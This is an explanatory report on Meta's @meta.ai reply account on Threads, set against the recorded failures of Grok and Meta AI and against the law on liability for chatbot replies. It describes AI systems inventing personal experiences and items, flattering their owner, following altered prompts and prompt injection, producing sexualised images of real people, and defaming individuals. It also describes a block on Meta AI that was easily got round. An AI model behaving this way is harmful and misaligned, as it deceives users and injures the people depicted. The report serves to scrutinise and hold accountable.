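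None of these experiments measured how a conversation changes when a chatbot joins it. The closest evidence is a 2025 experiment by Møller and colleagues on AI tools in a realistic social media environment. According to a summary by Mei and colleagues, the tools led people to produce more content and engage with it more, but made the conversations worse and less authentic. Mei and colleagues also cite Argyle and colleagues (2023), who found that evidence-based suggestions from an AI improved the tone of conversations and people's sense that the other side was listening. AI can apparently make a discussion better or worse, but none of these studies tested what happens when a stranger asks it to rule on someone's post.

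### What carries over to Threads

How people use Grok is probably the best guide to how they will use @meta.ai. They will ask for all sorts of information, and some will ask whether posts are true, either sincerely or to score a point. Most answers will have few readers. The chatbot will usually reply before any journalist or volunteer does, and this advantage will be greater on Threads because users in the five test countries had no Community Notes as of September 2026. @meta.ai also has no local notes to improve its answers, whereas Grok used notes to improve its answers about the airport video.

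Grok's error rates do not apply to @meta.ai, because Muse Spark is a different model with different search software. Even the figures for Grok describe versions that xAI has since replaced. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models, including some from Meta. The models had to predict the ratings that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 claims, and they struggled until researchers gave them selected evidence. The accuracy of @meta.ai's replies may therefore depend as much on the quality of its search results as on the model.

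The findings about politics are also hard to apply to Meta AI because they concern Republicans, Democrats and a chatbot owned by Musk. People in Argentina or Malaysia have their own political divisions, and they may see Meta AI as neutral, as American or as a nuisance they can't block.

The largest gap in the evidence is Grok's accuracy in languages other than English. The comparisons with professional fact-checkers used English posts, and DFRLab did not report separate error rates for the Arabic and Spanish answers it collected. Bobek and colleagues found that 9.3% of questions to Grok were in Spanish and 5.3% in Arabic, so the public in the test countries is likely to use such a feature. Malay was not among the five most common languages. Researchers could repeat the comparison on Threads, but they would need fact-checkers who work in Malay, Arabic and Spanish.

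## When public AI replies went wrong

The studies of Grok mostly count factual errors, but the replies that caused the most trouble for Meta and xAI had other kinds of problems. An early case involved Meta AI, two years before the test on Threads.

### Meta AI in a parents' group, April 2024

In a private Facebook group for New York City parents, which had tens of thousands of members, someone asked about the city's programmes for gifted pupils. They wanted to hear from people with a "2e" (twice exceptional) child, one who is both academically gifted and disabled. Meta AI wrote the top-ranked comment, in which it claimed to have such a child. It named the school, praised the teachers and said it had heard "mixed reviews" of another set of programmes. 404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* confirmed that the post was real.

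When members of the group challenged the chatbot, it apologised and wrote that it was "just a large language model" without experiences or children. The comments then disappeared, according to an Associated Press (AP) report in Newsday (2024). It is unclear who removed them or how long they had been up.

The parent had asked other parents the question. According to Facebook's help page at the time, Meta AI would join a group conversation if someone invited it or if a question went unanswered for an hour. Administrators could turn it off. In a Boston-area forum for giving away unwanted things, a member posted a list of items they were looking for. Exactly one hour later, the chatbot offered two items that didn't exist, a "gently used" camera and an air conditioner that it "never ended up using".

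Meta said the technology was new and would not always respond as intended. It promised to keep improving the features but announced no specific fix. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado Boulder, gave a better explanation in Discover Magazine. A model trained on millions of posts from Facebook groups will continue the patterns in them. In a support group, people usually answer a question from their own experience, and in a giveaway group they offer an item. The chatbot wrote typical answers, but they would have been useful only if the experience and the camera had been real.

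### Grok and South Africa, May 2025

At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt for Grok's replies on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. There is no evidence that South Africa has organised killings of white farmers, but Musk, who was born there, had often promoted the claim of a genocide.

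Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok with a photo from a dog show and the question "is this true?", and it replied about white genocide. According to the AP's report in Newsday (2025), Golbeck noticed that Grok's replies kept making nearly the same points, whereas a chatbot's answers usually vary. Golbeck concluded that someone had told Grok to give this response and accidentally made it appear far too often.

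Grok did not always endorse the claim. In one reply to a question about a baseball pitcher's pay, it didn't mention baseball but called the claim "highly debated" and said South African courts had described it as imagined.

The episode lasted "a few hours", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), and by the next day the replies had disappeared. Late that evening xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The AP attributed the change to an employee. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* noted that xAI's statement did not use the word "employee". It speculated that Musk was responsible but admitted it had no proof.

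Gizmodo found a possible motive. The day before, Musk had shared a post claiming that each white cross in a long line stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of every race. But Gizmodo also noted that an employee who had seen Grok contradict Musk could have made the change to please him.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It also promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, because someone had got round the existing ones. This had happened before. In February users had found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had not asked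 anyone for confirmation, and the company reversed the change.

### "MechaHitler", July 2025

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added new lines to Grok's published instructions. They told it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic replies. A troll account with a Jewish surname had described children killed in the Texas floods as "future fascists", and Grok responded by linking such surnames to anti-white activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it recommended Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

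Musk's first explanation, the next day, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. This can't be the whole cause, because Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting.

xAI apologised that Friday and gave a more detailed account. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update had accidentally brought back old instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours, until the company disabled the replies on the afternoon of 8 July. To find the cause, its engineers had tested the instructions in parts and identified three troublesome passages. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI,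 these led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

This account is specific and plausible, but it leaves out the "politically incorrect" line that xAI had deliberately added to Grok's instructions a few days earlier. xAI removed that line on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), so it presumably suspected at the time that the line was part of the problem. The new line and the old one about causing offence could easily have reinforced each other.

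xAI deleted the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. The earlier promise to publish prompts had helped a little. The Verge reported the "politically incorrect" line on 7 July, a day before the worst replies. But outsiders who read the current prompt would probably not have found the old instructions that xAI later blamed.

The episode also affected the next model, Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July. According to xAI, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so when people asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI also said that when people asked Grok 4 what it thought, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject to align itself with the company. xAI added instructions telling it to rely on its own analysis and to distrust outside sources about its identity.

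### Praise for Musk, November 2025

Over a day or two in November 2025, Grok rated Musk above almost anyone people compared him with. It described him as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, smarter than Albert Einstein and able to beat Mike Tyson in a fight. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reported that xAI then seemed to be deleting the most embarrassing posts and limiting further praise.

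Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated the chatbot. Some users were certainly trying to get absurd answers. But when someone asked Grok who the greatest person in modern history was, without mentioning Musk, it named him. Engadget noted that the praise began around the same time as an update to Grok 4.1. xAI did not answer Engadget's questions about the episode and sent only what sounded like an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

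Neither the update nor manipulation has been proven to be the cause. In July, xAI added an instruction for Grok not to take its opinions from Musk's stated beliefs. If that instruction was still in place, it did not stop Grok from flattering him.

### Sexualised images, December 2025 to January 2026

Grok's account could also alter pictures. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted over 4.4 million in the next nine, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

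Conger and colleagues estimated how many of these images were sexualised, as did the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) had already examined a sample from the first days of the trend.

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women, identified by two AI models, with some checked by hand | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
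| CCDH | A random 20,000 from 11 days starting on 29 December | People of any age or sex in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | About 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

The CCDH's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days. The Times also chose a cautious estimate. All three counts are based on what the images show, so none measures how many depicted real people who had not consented. Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech, so it is not a neutral party, but a large share of the images in the other two counts also showed sexualised or scantily dressed people.

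The estimate for children is less precise. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated from them that Grok had made more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty. AI Forensics reported that 2% of the images in its sample showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure includes 18-year-olds and images that were not sexual.

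Websites for making fake sexual images already existed. One of the largest, Mr. Deepfakes, had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. But on X, anyone could make such an image by replying to a stranger's photo, and the result appeared in the same conversation. One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under an altered picture of herself.

On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later it announced that the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's own app or website. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still online, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an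 estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

X's public statements did not explain why Grok had accepted the requests. X wrote that it had "zero tolerance" for such material, and Musk warned that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences". In *grok*, a page of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Bode contrast this warning with Musk's earlier enthusiasm for the trend. In July 2026 xAI sued a user over such images. The company still faces lawsuits from several US states (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026; MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026).

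### Later episodes in 2026

In March 2026 people began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments, and it responded with abuse of Islam and Hinduism. It also mocked fatal football disasters and falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 fans died. When users objected, Grok defended the Hillsborough post as "exaggerated" banter that someone had requested, according to *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026).

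The posts that Sky News reported to X disappeared. An X representative later told British MPs that what had happened was "unacceptable" and that the company was working on "robust guardrails", according to Sky News' *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (2026).

In August users manipulated Grok into posting a false accusation against Musk and a call for violence against him. Grok later attributed this to prompt injection and wrote that the accusation had no basis, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026). Chatbots can invent explanations for their own behaviour, so Grok's account is weak evidence, but it matches what reporters found.

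Later that month, Grok gave users nonsensical answers, which the American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributed to a technical glitch. Gibberish embarrasses the operator but probably misleads fewer people than a fluent false answer, because readers can see that something is wrong.

### Could the same things happen on Threads?

A change to Grok's instructions caused its replies about South Africa and, by xAI's account, its antisemitic replies too. @meta.ai almost certainly has a system prompt, and Meta could make a similar mistake. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team has blamed built-in prompts for messages that the Muse agent seemed to invent. xAI publishes Grok's prompts, but outsiders can't read the one for @meta.ai, so they would have to infer any change from its replies, as Golbeck did with Grok.

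Grok also copied the tone of the people around it, both in July 2025 and when users asked for vulgarity. @meta.ai may pick up the tone of a cruel joke, because it has to read at least the post it is asked about and its introduction offers comedy as well as context. In Meta's tests, Muse Spark was also fairly sycophantic and followed hidden instructions more often than its main rivals did. A filter could stop the worst replies, but Grok still posted the abuse about religions eight months after xAI announced in July 2025 that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it.

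Meta has the same conflict of interest as xAI, because it owns the network, the model and the account. Someone might ask @meta.ai about a lawsuit against Meta or about its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. There is no public evidence that it favours either, but the launch coverage quoted none of its answers. Ownership does not guarantee flattery, since Grok publicly criticised Musk in November 2026 over who he associated with, according to *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026). A slight bias would be harder to spot than Grok's praise for Musk's boxing, because an answer could be accurate in every sentence and still give most of its space to Meta's side.

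The image failure can't happen on Threads as long as @meta.ai replies only in text, but Meta described this limit as temporary. If Meta added the AI photo editing it already offers on Instagram to @meta.ai, the feature would need strict limits from the start.

False claims of personal experience are less likely on Threads than they were in the Facebook groups, because @meta.ai replies only when someone tags it, not when a question goes unanswered. Its name also identifies it as an AI, but that is only partial protection, since the comment in the parents' group also appeared under the name Meta AI and Facebook still ranked it first. Muse Spark can draw on locals' posts about a place, and if it copies their wording too closely, it could recommend a restaurant as though it had eaten there.

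### Whether Meta has been more cautious than X

At the launch of the test, both Engadget and MediaPost considered Meta's chatbot better safeguarded than Grok, though MediaPost gave no evidence.

The record supports Engadget on hate speech and sexual images. xAI told Grok to make politically incorrect claims, and Musk helped popularise the bikini pictures. X also left sexual image generation available in Grok's app after restricting the public account. Meta, by contrast, began with text replies in five countries. Сизов (2026) reports in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* that a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, has alleged in a lawsuit that the company neglected Grok's safety and dismissed him for complaining about it. These are one side's claims in a legal dispute, but if Kim is right, the companies differed well before Grok's replies reached the public.

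Meta's shorter list of scandals is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Grok has answered millions of tags in public, while most of Meta AI's conversations are private, so outsiders see far fewer of Meta AI's mistakes. A small test would also produce fewer incidents even if the two chatbots were equally unreliable.

Meta has been less careful about where it puts its chatbots and what they claim to be. Meta AI joined conversations among parents who had not invited it. Fortune (2025) reported that one of the Instagram profiles Meta deleted in January 2025 had claimed a race and gender its creators did not share, then said so and wrote that it "perpetuates harm".

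## Legal responsibility for what an AI account says

If someone on Threads falsely accuses a builder of fraud, US law lets the builder sue that person but usually not Meta. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Without this protection, a company that hosts millions of posts a day could be sued over any of them. It is less clear that Section 230 covers a reply from @meta.ai, because Meta's own software writes the reply and Meta's account posts it.

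Suppose Omar writes that a builder does shoddy work, and Carla tags @meta.ai to ask whether the builder is honest. The chatbot replies, falsely, that a court convicted the builder of fraud. Section 230 would normally protect Meta from a suit over Omar's post or Carla's question, since Meta only hosts them. But Section 230 does not protect a company that is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, and the chatbot, not a user, wrote the sentence about the conviction.

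If Meta lost this protection, the builder would still have to prove defamation, which in most US states means showing that a false and damaging statement about them reached other people and that Meta was at fault.

### The argument over Section 230

The main legal argument for protecting AI output is that a model learns from what other people have written, so its answers only "remix" their information. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* rejects this argument for cases where the false information did not exist in any form until the chatbot published it. If @meta.ai had replied only that Omar considered the builder's work shoddy, Meta could plausibly argue that it was passing on Omar's opinion, but it could not argue this about a conviction that the model had invented.

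Another argument is that the output depends on what the user asks for, and that the tool works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, note that courts have protected simpler tools, such as software that suggests keywords to advertisers, on similar grounds. But those tools left the choice of words to the advertiser, whereas Carla asked a question and did not choose the words of the answer.

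ITIF's *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023) warned that a flood of lawsuits would stifle innovation and urged Congress to expand the law to cover AI-generated content. That recommendation suggests that the existing text does not clearly cover such content.

Many prominent lawyers think that Section 230 does not give AI companies immunity for what their chatbots write. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, holds this view, according to Reason. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a hearing, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI*. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer also take this view in *Can AI Libel You?*, but none of these opinions binds a court.

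AI companies have been reluctant to ask a judge whether Section 230 protects them from liability for what their chatbots say. Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, did not claim that protection when a family sued it over a teenager's death, a lawyer told Fortune (2025). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that companies have little to gain by risking a bad precedent because they can often win on other grounds, for example by arguing that nobody could reasonably take the output as a statement of fact.

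Meta did raise Section 230 as a defence in two cases about fraudulent advertisements for penny stocks, and Judge Richard Seeborg in California ruled on both on 24 March 2026. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had shown the advertisements to likely victims. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*, Seeborg held that Section 230 protected this targeting because the tools were neutral about content. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI had written text and made images for the scammers, and Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that if a scammer asked for an advertisement promising high returns and the AI added a new sales pitch, the scammer had not come up with those words and "it was all Meta".

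The court dismissed *Bouck* in June anyway, because federal securities law ruled out the plaintiffs' claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog. Seeborg had only assumed that the allegations were true, and never decided whether Meta's tools had written the advertisements.

The distinction between the two cases still fits Threads well. When Threads recommends Omar's post to more people, it does roughly what Meta's targeting tools did in *Suddeth*. When @meta.ai invents a conviction, it does what the plaintiffs in *Bouck* described, and arguably contributes more to the content, since the scammers had asked for a particular message. Other uses of AI may still be protected. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California found that X did not lose immunity by using generative AI to moderate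 posts, according to Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*.

A US court has ruled on Section 230 and generative AI, but not on whether the law covers a chatbot's answer in a public conversation. That question still appeared unsettled in December 2026. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a follow-up by the same law firm, Crowell, advised in August that the closer a feature comes to producing original output, the more likely it is to lose immunity.

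An appeals court may not settle the matter soon. In August 2026, in a different case, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, held that Meta could not immediately appeal a judge's refusal to grant it immunity. Cope (2026) criticised the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, because it will make companies fight long and expensive lawsuits. The decision also means that a company that loses the immunity argument early may settle before any higher court considers it.

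### Grok's false statement about Campact

A German court has already ruled on a public reply from an AI account. On 6 August 2025, Grok answered someone on X with a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a political campaign group, and Grok wrote that a high share of the group's money came from federal funds. It named the news programme Tagesschau and parliamentary reports as its sources.

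Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and asked the Hamburg Regional Court (Landgericht, or LG) to stop xAI from repeating the claim. It argued that the statement violated its personality rights, which in Germany protect the reputation of associations as well as people. xAI had a chance to respond but offered no evidence that the statement was true. On 23 September the court granted a temporary injunction, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach.

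In a few paragraphs of reasoning, LG Hamburg (2025) found that an average reader would take the reply as a factual claim, even knowing that an AI had written it. Grok had described its statements as fact-based, and the court thought this would lead users to give them particular weight. It found that xAI was responsible for the statements because it ran the account and had made them its own by presenting them there.

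Meta would have trouble distinguishing @meta.ai from Grok on that last point, because Meta also runs its account and puts its name on it. Meta might have a better argument about how readers understand the replies. It invited people to tag @meta.ai for comedy as well as context, so a court might not treat every reply as a factual claim, though a reply saying that a builder has a criminal conviction does not read like a joke.

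The order is more useful as an example than as a precedent, because it was a temporary measure granted without an oral hearing and xAI had not contested the facts. Under German procedure, xAI had to show that the damaging claim was plausibly true, so the court decided much of the case on the basis of xAI's silence. Campact did not ask for damages, and the court did not consider whether the outcome would be different if a company had warned readers about errors or removed the post as soon as someone complained. Grok's reply was still online when the court ruled.

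The court also found that it could hear a case against an American company, because Grok had written in German, under a German post, for German readers and about a German association. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* points out that the court did not rely on the mere fact that people in Germany can use Grok. A company can therefore face a claim in Germany over an answer it generated abroad, but not necessarily over every answer that someone in Germany might read.

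A second German court reached a similar conclusion about Google eight months later. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had associated two Munich publishers with scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. None of the pages the summaries linked to made that association. The Munich court treated the summaries as Google's own content, unlike a list of search results, according to a post by Glyn Moody on Techdirt's *liability* page. Its order, LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026), bans Google from claiming that one of the publishers commits fraud or is known for it. This ruling makes it seem less likely that the Hamburg decision resulted only from xAI's silence, though it too came from a regional court in interim proceedings.

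### Robby Starbuck and Meta AI

Meta settled a defamation suit over its own chatbot before a court ruled. The suit was brought by Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. On 5 August 2024 an X user replied to him with a screenshot in which Meta AI falsely placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck had been at home in Tennessee. When he asked the chatbot about himself, it added that he had been arrested.

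His lawyers wrote to Meta the same day. Four days later they received an email from a Facebook support address. His complaint, *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025), quotes the email, which denied that Meta was responsible for the content and suggested contacting "the party responsible for posting the content". This looks like a standard reply to complaints about users' posts, and it made little sense here because Meta's own chatbot had written the statements.

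Meta's outside lawyer later told Starbuck's lawyer that the company had improved the chatbot's answers about him. She also argued that Meta AI's disclaimer covered the possibility of mistakes, and that other AI tools had given similar answers. She considered the matter closed. According to the complaint, in December Meta AI was still saying that Starbuck had been at the riot, and told one of his relatives that photos and videos showed him there.

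By April 2025 Meta AI's website refused to answer questions about Starbuck, but the block was easy to get around. When Starbuck asked who had changed diversity policies at several companies, the chatbot named him, and its next answer brought up the riot again. The voice version claimed he had pleaded guilty to a crime and suggested that the authorities consider taking away his children.

Starbuck sued in Delaware that month for more than $5 million. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised publicly and admitted that Meta's fix had not addressed the underlying problem (Parvini, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*, AP, 2025). The two sides settled in August. Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and false answers, and Meta would not disclose financial terms or whether it was paying him (Duffy, *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as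 an AI advisor*). The case was then dismissed "with prejudice", so Starbuck cannot bring the same claim again (*Filmmaker, Meta Dismiss Suit Claiming AI Falsely Parroted Jan. 6 Accusations*, Mealey's, 2025).

The settlement sets no precedent on defamation or Section 230. Companies settle for many reasons, including bad publicity, and Kaplan's apology was not a legal admission of defamation. The case is more useful as evidence of how hard it is to correct a chatbot. Meta could delete a false reply on Threads within seconds, but the model could still write the same thing in another thread an hour later.

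### What Starbuck's case against Google adds

Starbuck also sued Google, and that case has gone further. He alleges that between August and October 2025 its AI tools made 22 false statements about him, including that he had been accused of raping a minor and that he had shot a man in the leg. In July 2026 Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google*. Google had not invoked Section 230 in its motion and had accepted, for the sake of argument, that AI output can be defamatory.

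Much of the dispute is about fault. A public figure in the US must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A language model has no knowledge in the legal sense, so Starbuck must eventually show that the responsible people at Google had it. He relies partly on letters he sent to Google's lawyers before the 22 statements. Adams held that the letters could support his case, because the people in charge might have learned of the problem and done nothing.

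Adams also accepted much weaker evidence at this stage. Google's AI had allegedly told Starbuck that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had deliberately biased it against him. Chatbots often invent such things. But Delaware judges must let a case proceed if the plaintiff could conceivably win, so Adams left the question of whether the chatbot's statements were true for the next stage.

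Google cited *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case in which a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely accused him of embezzlement. OpenAI won in May 2025. The evidence showed that the person who received the answer had seen warnings about errors and could not reasonably have believed the accusation. It also showed that nobody at OpenAI had reason to expect that particular falsehood. Adams found the comparison premature because the Georgia court had ruled after the parties exchanged evidence, while in the Google case there was not yet any evidence of what warnings users had seen.

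Meta would find it harder to rely on warnings for replies on Threads than for a private chat, because many people who read an @meta.ai reply may never have seen a warning. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told the AP that "a blanket disclaimer doesn't fix everything", though it can make a statement sound less like a factual claim.

Public replies would also make parts of a defamation case easier to prove. Starbuck has to prove that other people received Google's statements, whereas anyone could see that @meta.ai had posted a reply in a public thread. If the person described in the reply reported the mistake and Meta left the reply up, that person would also have better evidence of fault. The builder in the earlier example would probably need less evidence of fault, since US states generally let private individuals win by proving negligence.

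### How governments responded to Grok's images

A defamation suit needs a victim with the money and patience to bring it. Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue, and several did after Grok posted sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily restricted access to Grok in January. Malaysia was one of the countries where Meta began testing @meta.ai four months later.

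The European Commission opened proceedings against X that month under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act. These laws regulate how a company runs its service, so a regulator can ask whether X should have foreseen the problem before releasing the feature. Opening an investigation does not establish that X broke the law.

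In the US, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI in January to demand that it prevent such images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Three teenage victims from Tennessee sued in California in March in a case that could test Section 230, according to Miller (2026), *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*. xAI has tried to move a proposed class action by four other victims from San José to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

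Minnesota went further and, from 1 August 2026, banned AI tools that generate nude or sexual images of real people. xAI sued to block the law shortly before it took effect and told the court it would suspend features in the state to avoid fines. In September a judge let Minnesota keep enforcing the law while the case continues, and xAI gave notice that it would appeal, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Such laws would affect @meta.ai only if Meta let it produce images.

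### The test countries and a European launch

Neither Section 230 nor the German rulings bind courts in the five test countries. Anyone suing there over a false @meta.ai reply would have to rely on local law, and the court might first have to decide, as the Hamburg court did, whether it could hear a case against a foreign company. A Spanish reply about a Mexican builder, written for a Mexican user, would have the same kind of local connection that persuaded the Hamburg court, but Mexican courts apply their own rules.

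Meta would also have to follow the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act if it brought the feature to the EU. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. An organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that an AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

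As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to mark their output in a software-readable form.

People can probably tell largely from the account's name that they are dealing with an AI. Marking the text is harder, because a reply of a few hundred characters has little room for a hidden signal, and retyping the text would remove it. Meta could meet all these duties and still publish a false accusation. The Hamburg court has already held that a company is not excused for posting a statement because readers know an AI wrote it.
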